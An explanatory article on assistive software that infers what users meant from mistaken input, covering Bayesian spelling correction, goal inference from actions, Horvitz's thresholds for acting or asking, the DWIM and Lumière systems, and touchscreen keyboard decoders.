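# Assistive AI that infers what a user meant from mistakes and corrects them

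## How a helper can read a goal from a faulty action

Some assistive programs and robots treat a person's input as imperfect evidence of a goal, rather than carrying it out exactly. They estimate the goal, then block, replace, complete or ask about the input. Touchscreen keyboards do this, as do some mathematics tutors, robot arms, cars and agents built on language models. Working out what a person is trying to achieve from what they do or say is called goal inference.

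Peter Norvig works through a simple typing example in O'Reilly's *Spelling Correction*. Someone enters "two of thew". "Thew" is an obscure English word for muscle, but it is also what appears when a finger slips off the "e" of "the" and hits the neighbouring "w". A program that executes input literally keeps "thew", while one that infers goals compares the two explanations and will probably write "the".

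Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, call a machine that follows orders literally "blindly obedient". They argue that a self-driving car should give way to an owner who tries to take over because it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. Both people have made the same request, so the car can treat them differently only if it has some estimate of what each of them wanted.

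### Bayes' rule for an intended input

That estimate comes from Bayes' rule. Write g for a goal the person might have and x for the input that arrived:

P(g | x) = P(x | g) × P(g) / P(x)

P(g) is the prior, the probability the helper assigns to each goal before receiving the input. P(x | g) is the error model, the helper's assumption about how likely each input, including a faulty one, is when the person means g. The result, P(g | x), is the posterior, the probability of the goal given the input. P(x) is the same for every goal, so a helper that only needs to rank goals can ignore it and multiply the prior by the error model.

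Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, set out the version for typing. In the noisy channel view, the writer had a correct word in mind and something distorted it on its way to the machine. The program takes each candidate word, looks up how often that distortion would yield the letters on the screen, and weights the answer by how common the word is in that context. For "two of thew" they score five candidates:

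| Word the writer meant | Chance of then typing "thew" | Chance of the word after "two of" | Product (× 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.000007 | 0.48 | 333 |
| thew | 0.95 | 0.0000000995 | 9.45 |
| thaw | 0.001 | 0.00000021 | 0.0209 |
| threw | 0.000008 | 0.00000089 | 0.000713 |
| Thwe (a surname) | 0.000003 | 0.0000000052 | 0.00000156 |

The error model favours "thew" by a factor of about 136,000, since people usually type the word they mean, but the prior favours "the" by a factor of nearly five million. So "the" is more probable overall, and dividing 333 by the sum of the column gives it a posterior of about 0.97.

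That figure depends heavily on the 0.95, which assumes that people get one word in twenty wrong. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the same program would keep "thew" if the error rate were low enough. If the probability of each typo shrinks in proportion to the error rate, the posterior of "the" falls to 0.87 for a typist who gets one word in a hundred wrong, and below about one error in 670 words the program keeps "thew". So a helper needs an estimate of how often a person makes mistakes to judge whether an input was one.

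The prior matters as much, and a crude one can mislead. Jurafsky and Martin apply the same procedure to the misspelling "acress", using a prior based only on each word's overall frequency, and "across" narrowly beats "actress". But the writer meant "actress", as the surrounding phrase "versatile acress whose" shows. Under a prior that accounts for the two neighbouring words, "actress" is favoured by about 210 to 1.

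Even with correct arithmetic, the helper also cannot infer a goal missing from its list of candidates, because that goal has a prior of zero and its posterior stays at zero whatever the person does. The five candidates above leave out "them", which is thousands of times more common after "two of" than "thaw". If the writer meant "them", the helper still chooses "the" with 97% confidence. This is a small case of misspecification, where the helper's model omits the person's real goal or misdescribes how the person makes mistakes.

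### From keystrokes to actions

For a joystick movement or a step through a building there is no table of common typos. The helper needs some general account of which actions a person with a given goal would take, and the usual choice is to assume that people are noisily rational (also called Boltzmann-rational): they choose better actions more often than worse ones. In the form Milli and colleagues use,

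P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(Q(s, a; θ) / β)

Here θ stands for what the person wants, s for the situation, and Q for how good action a is in that situation for someone who wants θ. The parameter β sets how error-prone the person is. As β approaches zero the person always picks the best action, and as it grows very large the person picks at random. (Some papers multiply by the parameter instead of dividing, so that a higher value means fewer errors.)

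Suppose a person in a powered wheelchair reaches a fork, with the kitchen on the left and the bedroom on the right, and pushes the stick left. Going the right way is worth one unit more than going the wrong way. With β at 1, someone bound for the kitchen pushes left 73% of the time, and someone bound for the bedroom pushes left by mistake 27% of the time. If it is late and the helper's prior for the bedroom is 90%, the push lowers that only to 77%, so the helper still reads it as an error. If the helper instead assumes a much steadier hand, with β at 0.25, the same push makes the kitchen 86% likely.

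Inferring goals from actions in this way has its roots in psychology. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum described people as understanding one another's actions by inverting a model in which agents tend to act rationally towards their goals. The three researchers developed the idea in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). Unlike an onlooker, a helping machine changes the scene with its own moves. If it steers towards the kitchen and then counts the progress as a sign that the person wanted the kitchen, its own move makes it more confident in its guess. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) therefore treats the helper's moves as outside interventions, not as evidence of the person's plan.

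### Four explanations for one wrong turn

Suppose a driver is heading for the station and turns left where the route goes right. She may have moved the wheel too early, which is a slip, meaning a one-off failure to carry out what she knew and intended. She may have made a bad plan, choosing left because it looked shorter and not thinking far enough ahead to see that the road is a dead end. She may falsely believe that the station is on the left. Or she may be going left on purpose to buy flowers first, in which case she has made no error.

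The four cases call for different help. Straightening the wheel corrects the slip. It does little for the false belief, because she'll turn left again at the next chance, and in the flowers case it only gets in her way.

Noisy rationality accounts for slips well but other mistakes poorly, and *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) shows why. The formula needs the value of every action, and the paper's version gets those values by planning exhaustively. The modeled person therefore knows exactly where each action leads and errs only when choosing among them. If a real person takes an action that permanently puts their goal out of reach, the model treats that action as nearly impossible for someone with that goal and infers a different one.

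One experiment tested this with a maze puzzle in which coloured gems lie behind locked doors and each key works once. In one sequence, the player uses a key on the first door towards the red gem without first collecting two other keys, and gets stuck at a second door. The 18 people included in the analysis recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the player would never reach it. At that moment, the noisily rational model lowered the probability that the red gem was the goal and raised the probability for the yellow gem, the only one still reachable without a key. A richer model, which allowed for short-sighted plans as well as slips, closely matched the human judgements across all 16 sequences (a correlation of 0.87).

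A second experiment, based on answers from 27 people, included players who were confused about the goal itself. A player who wants to spell "pear" in lettered blocks stacks "paer". People read this as a misspelling of "pear", but the noisily rational model favoured "reap", because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

This is decent evidence that noise alone is the wrong error model for people who plan badly. It is weaker evidence for the richer model as a basis for assistance, because the researchers designed the sequences to contain the kinds of mistake their model describes, and they measured agreement with onlookers without helping anyone. In the maze, the richer model did slightly worse than the simple one on sequences that contained only slips. The richer model's account of planning comes from *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann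 and colleagues, 2020), which assumes that a person searches ahead only up to a limited budget, acts on the partial plan, and then plans again.

False beliefs need another error model, because a person with a false belief errs in the same direction every time, and random noise cannot describe that. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) starts from the observation that an action which is poor in the real world may be close to the best one in the world as the user imagines it. The method infers the user's mistaken picture of how actions affect the world, then uses it to infer the goal. This gave more accurate estimates of intent in simulation and in a study with 12 participants, though that is a small sample.

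Deliberate but unusual choices are hard for a helper to recognize. *Spellcheckers* reports a 1989 finding by Damerau and Mays that a rare word in someone's writing is more likely to be a correct spelling than an error. This finding is about rare words as a group, and "thew" is an exception because it is one stray key away from "the", the most common word in English. A helper that treats every rare word as an error, as it does "thew", will be wrong most of the time. Jurafsky and Martin warn that the basic noisy channel program tends to replace correct but rare words, such as names, with more frequent ones. More data on the person helps only up to a point, because behaviour alone can never separate an error from a preference. The helper also needs an assumption about how people err, which has to come from another source.

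### What a helper can do with its estimate

Once the helper has computed a posterior, it can respond in several ways. It can do nothing and leave "thew" on the screen. It can underline the word and suggest "the", or ask what the person meant and wait for an answer. It can filter the input, which means blocking it as unintended without replacing it, as a tablet does when it ignores the side of a hand resting on the glass. It can correct the input by replacing it with the one the person probably meant. The most ambitious response is to complete the task, such as by finishing the sentence or driving the wheelchair all the way to the kitchen.

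If the helper filters out an action by mistake, the person usually has to try again. A false correction, which changes an action the person intended, can do more harm because the helper carries out an action nobody chose, and the person may not notice.

### The threshold for acting unasked

To determine how sure a helper should be before it corrects without asking, Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, compares the expected utilities of acting and holding back. This gives four possible outcomes, since the person may or may not have the supposed goal in either case.

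Let p be the probability that the correction is right. Let G be the gain from a right correction, compared with leaving the input alone, and L the loss from a wrong one, compared with the same thing. Acting has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L, and doing nothing has a value of zero. Acting is better when pG > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > L / (L + G)

If a wrong correction does as much harm as a right one does good, the helper should act whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a right correction does good G and a wrong one does harm 30G, the helper should act only when its probability of being right is above 30/31, or about 0.968. A helper that is 95% sure should then leave the input alone, because the expected gain from correcting it is 0.95G and the expected loss is 1.5G. The posterior of 0.97 for "the" would be just above the threshold.

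G is easy to overestimate because it includes only what the helper adds. A person who would have spotted the typo and fixed it in a second gains very little from the correction, so the threshold is higher. Horvitz notes that the stakes also depend on the situation, since an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, and failing to act does more harm when the user is in a hurry.

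An easy undo lowers L, the loss from a wrong correction. Suppose G is 1 and L is 30, and an undo button reduces the loss to 2, for the time and irritation of using it. The threshold then falls from 0.968 to 2/3, so 95% confidence, which was too low before, is more than enough. This holds only if the person notices every wrong correction. If one in ten goes unnoticed and causes the full loss, the average loss is 4.8 and the threshold rises to about 0.83. An undo doesn't help when an action takes effect before anyone can press the button.

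The helper can also ask the person before acting. Suppose the answer is reliable and the interruption is a loss of c to the person, whatever the answer. Asking has an expected value of pG − c, so it beats doing nothing when p exceeds c/G. Acting unasked beats asking only when p exceeds 1 − c/L. With G at 1, L at 30 and c at 0.2, the helper should do nothing when p is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and about 0.993, and act unasked only above that. When c is this small, the option to ask raises the probability needed to act unasked, and the 0.97 for "the" is no longer enough. Horvitz derives the same two thresholds in a more general form, and Mutlu still presents them to interaction design students in 2026 as a choice between Act, Ask and Wait.

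Horvitz built the scheme into LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook mail program. When a user opens an email, LookOut estimates the probability that the user will want to schedule something, using a text classifier that he initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. It compares the estimate with two thresholds, which users can set, and then waits, asks the user, or opens the calendar and drafts the appointment. Horvitz held that under uncertainty it is better to do less but do it correctly, so when LookOut can't determine a day and time from the message, it opens the calendar at the most likely week and leaves the rest to the user.

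## DWIM and Lumière, two early assistants that guessed what users meant

About thirty years before LookOut, Warren Teitelman, a programmer at the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, wrote a facility called DWIM ("Do What I Mean") for the firm's version of the programming language Lisp. In *History of Interlisp*, Teitelman traces the idea to a night at a teletype whose sticking keys doubled the letters he typed. He thought any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have understood him, and he saw no reason why the computer shouldn't. He also remembered his dismay in 1960, when a FORTRAN compiler stopped and reported that he had misspelled "DIMENSION" on line 70, even though it had evidently identified the right word. He dates DWIM to 1970, while Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* gives 1968.

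### How DWIM found the word

DWIM acted only when a program failed. When the Lisp interpreter reached an undefined function or variable name, it would normally stop with an error, but with DWIM switched on, it passed the name to DWIM first. The failure was good evidence of a mistake, so DWIM only needed to find a replacement. It could not catch a wrong name that was already defined.

*Automated programmering* (Teitelman, 1972) gives the example of a user who types "DEFIN" when defining a function called FACT. DWIM prints "=DEFINE" and carries out the command. When the user then types "FATC" to test the function, DWIM corrects that too, because it has kept a record of the names the user works with.

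Interlisp's *Automatic Error Correction*, a chapter of the manual for the later version of the system, describes how DWIM searched for the intended name. DWIM compared the unknown name with a short list that suited the context, such as the variables of the function in which the error occurred, or functions the user had recently typed. For each candidate, it counted the disagreements, divided by the length of the longer word and subtracted the result from one. "CONX" differs from "CONS" in one letter out of four, so their agreement is 75%. Most searches required at least 70%, which allowed one wrong letter in a four-letter word but not in a three-letter word. If two candidates tied, as "COND" and "CONS" do for "CONZ", DWIM made no correction.

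DWIM did not count doubled letters or a missed shift key as disagreements. It ignored a swapped pair of letters if the word had no other mistake. It could also read an 8 or a 9 inside an unknown name as a parenthesis typed without the shift key, and rebuild the expression around it.

This scheme uses no probabilities, but its list of names acts as a crude prior, since a name missing from it can't be chosen. The scoring rule acts as an error model, which users could adjust a little. A setting for fast typists, who swap letters more often, raises the agreement between "IPULX" and "IPLUS" from 60%, which is too low for a correction, to 80%, which passes the usual threshold.

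### When it asked and when it acted

If the mistake was in a line the user had just typed, DWIM corrected it immediately, printed the new spelling and carried on. Correcting a mistake in a stored program would change the program itself, so in "cautious" mode, the default, DWIM displayed the change and waited for approval. In "trusting" mode it made most changes without asking, though it still asked before splitting two words the user had run together. If the user didn't answer within a set time, DWIM usually made the change.

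Teitelman later remembered the rule differently. In his 2008 history, he wrote that the closeness of the match determined both whether DWIM asked the user and whether it took silence as a yes or a no. The manual and the 1972 paper were written while people were using the system, so they are probably more reliable.

He justified letting DWIM act so freely by arguing that a wrong correction did little harm. The user could undo any correction, and would have had to step in anyway because the original input had caused an error. The manual gives one exception in a footnote, which is that a wrong correction might start a computation that destroyed information before the user could interrupt it. According to the footnote, this had not yet happened.

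There is little evidence of how accurate DWIM was. The manual's claim that DWIM almost never corrected an error wrongly is based on experience with "perhaps fifty different users." Teitelman collected statistics from 11 sessions by eight users, most of whom did not know that anyone would see the statistics, but he counted only how many spelling corrections DWIM made, not how many were wrong.

### The complaint about DWIM, and the deleted files

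Teitelman himself acknowledges that some people reviled DWIM. According to the Jargon File, a collection of programmers' slang, he wrote it to fix his own typing errors, and it often botched corrections for people who made different ones. Some of them claimed that the name stood for "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine!" The complaint that DWIM was fitted to his errors is plausible, because the idea came from his own sticking keys and doubled letters were among the mistakes it allowed for. But nobody seems to have measured how much worse it worked for others.

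The same entry describes an incident at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where Teitelman moved in 1972. He had added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter there, and a colleague typed "delete *$" to remove old backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. There were no such files, so the program displayed a message that it was treating the command as "delete *", which means every file, and began to delete them. The colleague managed to stop the machine after losing about half a dozen files.

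This false correction caused a large loss. The colleague had typed exactly what he intended, and the right response was to delete nothing.

The evidence for this story is weak, however. It seems to come only from the Jargon File, whose entry gives no date, source or name for the victim. The opening line of the Jargon File (1993) lists "folklore, and humor" among its contents. Its *Revision History* records massive additions in 1990, so someone may have written the story down many years after the event. Teitelman leaves it out of his history. Later retellings add no evidence. In a forum thread called *A story about the history of IT I can't trace... Cite needed*, someone remembers the story as being about a Unix command that wiped a home directory, and a reply points back to the DWIM entry.

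The manual's scoring rule is also hard to reconcile with the story. "*$" and "*" agree on only one character out of two, or 50%, which is below the usual 70%. If the incident happened, the command interpreter probably used a looser rule than Lisp did. The footnote about destructive corrections doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns the Lisp facility and may be older than the incident.

### Lumière and the user who is stuck

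A person can be stuck in a spreadsheet without having typed anything invalid. To help them, an assistant must estimate what they are trying to do and whether they want help at all. Microsoft Research began trying to do this for Excel in 1993, and *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), a paper first presented in 1998, describes the attempt.

The team first tested whether people could work out what a user was trying to do. They gave volunteers of varying skill a set of spreadsheet tasks and told them an experimental help system would watch and offer advice. The "system" was an expert in another room who could see the volunteer's screen but did not know the tasks. The experts could infer the volunteers' goals, but they found it difficult and were often confused for a while first.

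Volunteers took advice seriously even when it was wrong, and began experimenting with whatever features the expert had mentioned. The expert then saw them using those features, took this as confirmation of the guess and gave more advice along the same lines. The same error occurs when a wheelchair steers towards the kitchen and then counts that movement as evidence that the user wants to go there. With practice, the experts learned to offer less advice, to break it into small steps and to begin with "if you are trying to do x".

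The researchers used these sessions to list signs that someone might need help. A user might search through several menus, pause after a burst of activity, or undo an action they had just taken. They might also close a dialog box without using it, dwell on one part of the document, or do something the long way when a shortcut exists.

The researchers connected such signs to needs in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each arrow has a set of probabilities for how one thing affects another. In one small part of the network, the task's difficulty and the user's expertise affect whether the user wants help. Wanting help makes a pause and a menu search more likely, but a distraction can also cause a pause.

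As an invented example of how the signs combine, suppose a user wants help 10% of the time. They pause in 60% of the moments when they want help and in 20% of the moments when they don't, perhaps because the phone rang. A pause then raises the probability that they want help to only 25%. Suppose they also search through menus in 50% of the moments when they want help and in 5% of the others. If the two signs are independent given whether the user wants help, seeing both raises the probability to 77%.

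Experts estimated many of the probabilities and how quickly old evidence should lose weight. They could give an action a half-life, measured in later user actions. The Excel prototype covered about 40 problems. If the user typed a question, the prototype combined the words in the question with evidence from the user's actions.

### When Lumière offered help

Lumière was designed to choose whatever action gave the user the highest expected utility, but the prototype used a simpler rule. It opened a small window of suggestions when the probability that the user needed help passed a threshold, which the user could adjust with a "volume control". Horvitz and colleagues only experimented with calculating the threshold by weighing benefits against drawbacks.

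The two rules are closely related because, as Horvitz later pointed out, any threshold implies a judgment about the harm and benefit of offering help. A user who sets it at 80% treats an unwanted offer as four times as bad as a welcome one is good. If the user ignored the window, it closed after a brief apology, and the prototype did not offer help again until its best guesses changed.

The paper explains the design and demonstrates the prototype but does not report how often the guesses were right or whether people finished tasks faster.

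### What reached Office 97

In January 1997 Microsoft released a descendant of Lumière as the Office Assistant, which presented its results through an animated character, chosen by the Office team, that many people remember as a paper clip. The team kept Bayesian inference about the user's goals and detailed information about the current document and view. They extended the inference to thousands of goals in each application, though with shallower models.

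The Assistant left out much of the rest of the prototype. It kept no lasting profile of the user and did not estimate their skill. It used only a few recent, simple actions, whereas the prototype had looked for patterns over time. When someone typed a question, it did not use what they had just been doing to interpret it. It also lacked the prototype's automatic offers of help, so users saw the results of the inference only when they asked.

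Many users disliked the Assistant, but neither the Lumière paper nor Horvitz's 1999 paper explains why. Leah Kaufman, who ran the sessions with the hidden experts, later ran studies with users of the Assistant. The Lumière paper acknowledges these studies but doesn't give their results. In 1999 Horvitz listed common failings of software agents in general, including poor guesses, bad timing and too little attention to the downsides of acting, but he did not apply the list to the Assistant.

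The paper's account of the shipped product rules out Lumière's inference as the cause of excessive interruptions, at least in Office 97. If the Assistant appeared uninvited, some other part of the software was responsible. The missing features might explain suggestions that didn't fit, since a program with no estimate of skill cannot distinguish a beginner's needs from an expert's, but that is a guess.

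### Acting, asking and staying silent

Horvitz's 1999 paper sets out twelve principles for software that shares the initiative with its user. Several amount to the reasoning behind LookOut's thresholds for acting, asking and waiting. The software should also be better than doing the job by hand, wait until the user can spare some attention, and be easy to call up and dismiss. It should limit the harm from wrong guesses, behave politely, remember recent exchanges, and keep learning from the user.

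DWIM does well on several of these. It intervened when an error had already interrupted the user's work, and it learned the names each user worked with. If the user had typed ahead before DWIM asked a question, it rang a bell and set those keystrokes aside so that it would not mistake them for an answer.

DWIM's weakness was that its 70% threshold stayed the same even when a wrong correction would do more harm. The threshold also measured spelling similarity rather than the probability that the correction was right. DWIM asked before changing a stored program, which the user could easily restore, but ran a corrected command line immediately. Under Horvitz's rule, an assistant would need far more confidence before deleting files than before displaying them, however closely the spelling matched.

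The Lumière prototype did better here, because it estimated the probability that help was welcome and let the user set how high that had to be. It was weaker at asking questions. The researchers had tried methods for choosing a useful question to ask, but the Excel prototype mostly watched and waited for the user to type a question. The Office Assistant used Bayesian inference only when the user asked for help. Waiting to be asked avoids badly timed offers, but it doesn't help a user who doesn't realise that help is available.

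Horvitz studied timing more in LookOut. He recorded how long several users read a message before opening the calendar, and found that the delay grew with the length of the message, up to a limit. LookOut therefore waited longer before offering help with a long email.

The systems also differed in what they did when users didn't respond. If a user ignored an offer from Lumière or a question from LookOut, the program withdrew, whereas DWIM usually went ahead with its correction. Teitelman recalled users fetching coffee and returning to find a computation finished, with several corrections made along the way. This was useful, and undo could reverse most wrong guesses, but users who had left the room couldn't interrupt a destructive computation.

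## How touchscreen keyboards decode the intended word

Like DWIM, phone keyboards guess what the user meant, but they do it for every word, not only after an error. A fingertip is large compared with an on-screen key and hides it, so people often hit a neighboring key. *Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers* (Ouyang, Rybach and colleagues, 2017) puts the error rate at 8 to 9% of letters, citing a 2012 study by Azenkot and Zhai. If the errors were independent, more than a third of five-letter words would contain at least one wrong letter.

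A touchscreen keyboard uses a program called a decoder to turn taps into words. In 2002, Goodman and colleagues were the first to combine a model of touches with a model of language in an on-screen keyboard. *Uncertain Text Entry on Mobile Devices* (Weir, Pohl and colleagues, 2014) reports that this cut errors by a factor of 1.67 to 1.87.

### Combining the taps with the context

A decoder applies Bayes' rule to a series of taps. For a word w spelled with the keys k₁ to kₙ, and taps at the points x₁ to xₙ,

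P(w | x₁ … xₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(x₁ | k₁) × … × P(xₙ | kₙ)

The language model supplies the prior, P(w), which is the probability of the word given the words before it. The spatial model acts as the error model and supplies the other terms, each of which is the probability that a tap would land where it did if the person were aiming for the corresponding key in the word. The decoder searches for the word with the highest product of these probabilities.

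In the usual spatial model, taps aimed at a key follow a bell curve around its centre. Suppose someone is typing the last word of "walk the dog" (the numbers here are invented). The first and third taps land exactly on the centres of "d" and "g". The second lands between "i" and "o", 0.45 of a key width from the centre of "i" and 0.55 from the centre of "o". The nearest keys therefore spell "dig".

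If the bell curve has a standard deviation of half a key width, and a tap in the exact centre of a key scores 1, the second tap scores 0.667 for "i" and 0.546 for "o". The decoder multiplies the scores of the three taps and weights the result by the language model:

| Word | Score of the three taps | Chance of the word after "walk the" | Product (× 1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dig | 0.667 | 0.0001 | 66.7 |
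| dog | 0.546 | 0.2 | 109,200 |
| fog | 0.074 | 0.00005 | 3.7 |
| dug | 0.015 | 0.00001 | 0.15 |

The taps slightly favour "dig", but "dog" wins by more than 1,600 to 1.

In this example, the language model would override even an accurate tap. If the second tap had landed in the exact centre of "i", "dog" would still have won by about 270 to 1, even if the person meant "dig". One remedy is to accept a key without consulting the language model when the tap lands close to the key's centre. *Can Capacitive Touch Images Enhance Mobile Keyboard Decoding?* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Cai and colleagues, 2024) used this rule for taps within a quarter of the key's width horizontally and a quarter of its height vertically.

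### How the decoder handles wrong, missing and extra letters

Google's 2017 decoder stores its models as finite-state transducers, which are networks of states joined by arrows. Each arrow can read one symbol, such as a tap on a key, and output another, such as a word. Each arrow also has a weight, which is higher for less probable steps, so the path with the lowest total weight is the most probable reading of the taps.

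The decoder combines three of these networks, one for taps on each key given the previous key, one for the spelling of words, and one for the probability of word sequences.

When someone types "tjis", the spatial model gives the second tap some probability of being an "h", because "h" is next to "j". The decoder therefore keeps "this" as a candidate, with a modest penalty. For a missing letter, as in "farenheit", the decoder can move past the first "h" in "fahrenheit" without using up a tap, and it adds a penalty for the omission. For an extra letter, as in "truely", it can skip the tap on "e" and stay at the same point in "truly".

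The spelling network also makes some keys optional, so that "Ive" can become "I've". An optional space lets the decoder separate words that someone has run together. *Neural Search Space in Gboard Decoder* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Google's Gboard keyboard, describes missing the space bar, or hitting "c", "v", "b" or "n" instead, as common and consequential mistakes.

These possibilities produce far too many paths for the decoder to examine them all, so it keeps the partial paths that score well and drops the others as the person types. It has little time for this because a key press should produce a visible response within about 20 milliseconds.

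### When the keyboard suggests and when it replaces

The decoder also scores the literal, the string of letters on the keys the person hit. The literal may be a name or slang word missing from the dictionary, so the decoder scores it with a separate model of letter sequences. Without this model, an unknown word would have a prior of zero.

High-scoring candidates appear in a strip above the keys, where the person can select one. The decoder replaces the typed text automatically only if the best candidate outscores it by a set margin, and only after the person types a space or punctuation. If the margin is too large, the keyboard leaves many typos in place even when it has found the right word, but a margin that is too small makes it change correct words.

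Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a keyboard that changes "you're far" to "you're fat". The "r" and "t" keys are neighbours, and the language model may give the second phrase a higher probability. To make such changes less likely, the decoder adds a penalty for replacing a valid word. In the "dig" example, if the penalty divided the score of "dog" by 100, "dog" would still be ahead of "dig" by about 16 to 1.

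Ouyang and colleagues do not say how large the margin or the extra penalty is. They justify the penalty by saying that people are annoyed when a keyboard changes a correct word, so it works much like the loss L in Horvitz's threshold. But like DWIM's threshold, the rule they describe is the same for a shopping list and a message to an employer.

### Waiting for more words

A decoder that waits longer before deciding has more evidence. Weir and colleagues tested this by recording 10 people typing without a backspace key, then running the taps through several correction strategies. Correcting each letter as it arrived worked worst, partly because it could not repair swapped letters such as "teh". Correcting the whole word at the next space or full stop worked better. A strategy that could revise all earlier letters after every tap did slightly worse than waiting for the end of the word, because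 its wrong insertions and deletions accumulated.

Google's 2017 decoder can also revise a word after the person has moved on to the next one. "Food" is a reasonable start to a sentence, but if the next word is "luck", the person probably meant "good". The researchers tested this on more than 3,000 tapped words from people told to type quickly and ignore mistakes. Revising earlier words reduced the share of wrong words from 5.78% to 5.07%. For swiped words, where a finger slides from letter to letter, the share fell from 11.51% to 9.20%.

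Swiping benefits more, probably because the finger's path is more ambiguous than a series of taps. "Pit", "pot" and "put" all follow the same straight line from "p" to "t" on a standard keyboard.

A late correction can surprise the person, and a wrong one takes time to fix. Ouyang and colleagues therefore suggest limiting such changes to very recent words and requiring high confidence. Some decoders, such as VelociTap by Vertanen and colleagues, wait for a whole sentence. *KeySense* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) credits VelociTap with showing that this delay improves speed and robustness. But *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed* (Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze, 2020) points out that correcting a whole phrase can change words far from where the person is typing, and the person may not notice.

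Designers face the same choice when they use a large language model to correct typing. *Typing Reinvented* (2025) describes a system that reads typing from muscle signals instead of a touchscreen. The system can call the language model after every space or once at the end of a sentence. The second option needs fewer calls and lets the model rewrite the whole sentence.

### Using the shape of the touch

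A keyboard can make fewer errors with better information about each tap, even if its language model stays the same. A phone's touch sensors record a low-resolution image, called a heatmap, of the finger's contact with the glass. The phone normally reduces this image to its central point, the centroid, and sends only that to the keyboard. Two taps with almost the same centroid can have different shapes, and the shape may show which key the person was aiming for.

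Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues recorded 57,369 taps by 24 people who copied phrases with two thumbs on a Pixel 6 Pro. When they used a language model and their other aids, a spatial model trained on centroids misread 2.87% of taps, while one trained on heatmaps misread 2.02%, about 30% fewer.

However, their results also include a simpler centroid method, which scores keys by their distance from the tap. With the same aids, it misread 2.50% of taps, fewer than the trained centroid model. The heatmap made about 19% fewer errors than this simpler method. In a later test with new people and new phrases, the best heatmap model made 20% fewer errors than the trained centroid model, but only 12% fewer than the simple one.

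The researchers then had 16 people type on phones that used either heatmaps or the trained centroid model. Heatmaps reduced the share of wrong words in English phrases from 5.28% to 3.60% and raised typing speed from 34.3 to 36.1 words per minute. Participants, who did not know which version they were using, also rated the heatmap version higher. This is good evidence that the shape of a touch is useful, but the test probably overstates the gain on an ordinary phone because the researchers left out the stronger centroid method and switched autocorrection off.

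### Neural and large-language-model decoders

The formula for combining taps treats them as independent. Kim, Yoo and Kim (2019) objected in *I-Keyboard* that this cannot capture how a typist's hands drift over time. They collected taps from 43 people typing on a blank touchscreen and trained a neural network to turn whole sequences of taps into text. They reported an average speed of about 46 words per minute, 19% faster than the baseline.

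Google was more cautious with Gboard. Zhang and colleagues kept the transducers and replaced only the language model. The old model used short runs of words, while the new one, a small neural network with 6.4 million parameters, can use more of the preceding text. Its vocabulary is 30,000 words, so the decoder falls back on simple word frequencies for the other 140,000 in its dictionary.

They tested the change on random samples of Gboard users, including 14 million who typed in US English. Their main measure was how often people changed a word, as an estimate of errors. The new model reduced this rate by 0.26% in US English and by 1.19% in British English, with other results in between. These reductions are relative, and people had been changing only 4.5 to 7% of words, so even the largest amounts to between five and eight fewer changed words in 10,000. Typing speed rose by at most 0.6%,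 and decoding took 17 to 28% longer.

The small gains are still informative because the keyboard had already been refined over a long period and the samples were enormous. However, the test counts a false correction as a success if the user doesn't notice it and so leaves the word unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the transducers with a fully neural decoder but did not adopt it. Engineers had spent a decade building knowledge of typing errors into the existing system, and a single neural model did not match its quality. Engineers can also repair a bad correction in a transducer by adjusting a weight, which they can't easily do in a neural network.

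*FUTO Swipe* (2026) presents a neural decoder for swipe typing that does not depend on a particular keyboard layout. Li and colleagues describe a smartphone decoder by Ma and colleagues that combines touch positions with a large language model's predictions.

Li and colleagues' system, KeySense, lets people rest all ten fingers on a tablet, which an ordinary on-screen keyboard would register as a burst of typing. KeySense first groups touches that begin within 100 milliseconds of each other and keeps only the one that moved furthest from where the fingers had recently been. In typing data from eight people, only about 2% of the gaps between deliberate keystrokes were this short, so the rule should discard few intended letters.

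A small language model then corrects the remaining letters, one word at a time. On artificial misspellings, its first choice was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 75.7% and 79.3% for two statistical decoders. The model gets less information than it might use, because KeySense has already reduced each touch to the nearest letter. Its input doesn't show whether a tap landed in the middle of "i" or almost on "o".

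Li and colleagues also compared KeySense with a conventional keyboard in a study of 12 people. By the final session, participants typed 28.3 words per minute with KeySense and 26.2 with the conventional keyboard. They rated KeySense much less physically demanding. These results support the system as a whole, but they don't separate the benefit of the language model from the benefit of resting one's hands.

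### Whether people type faster with autocorrection

A decoder can reduce errors in a test without saving people time. *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019), the largest study of whether decoders save time, provides favourable but uncertain evidence that they do. It analysed typing by 37,370 volunteers, who each copied 15 sentences on a typing-test website using their own phones.

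People who used only autocorrection averaged 43.4 words per minute, compared with 34.8 for people who used no aids. Those who used only word prediction, choosing words from the strip, averaged 32.8. These people chose their own settings, so those who used autocorrection may already have been faster typists. In a smaller sample of 1,475 people, selected to resemble the US population, the averages were 46.1 with autocorrection and 42.6 without aids, a difference that was not statistically significant.

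The way the researchers sorted people into groups adds to the doubt. The website had no access to phone settings, so they inferred autocorrection from sudden changes in the text. Someone who had autocorrection on but made no mistakes would have looked like someone who had it off.

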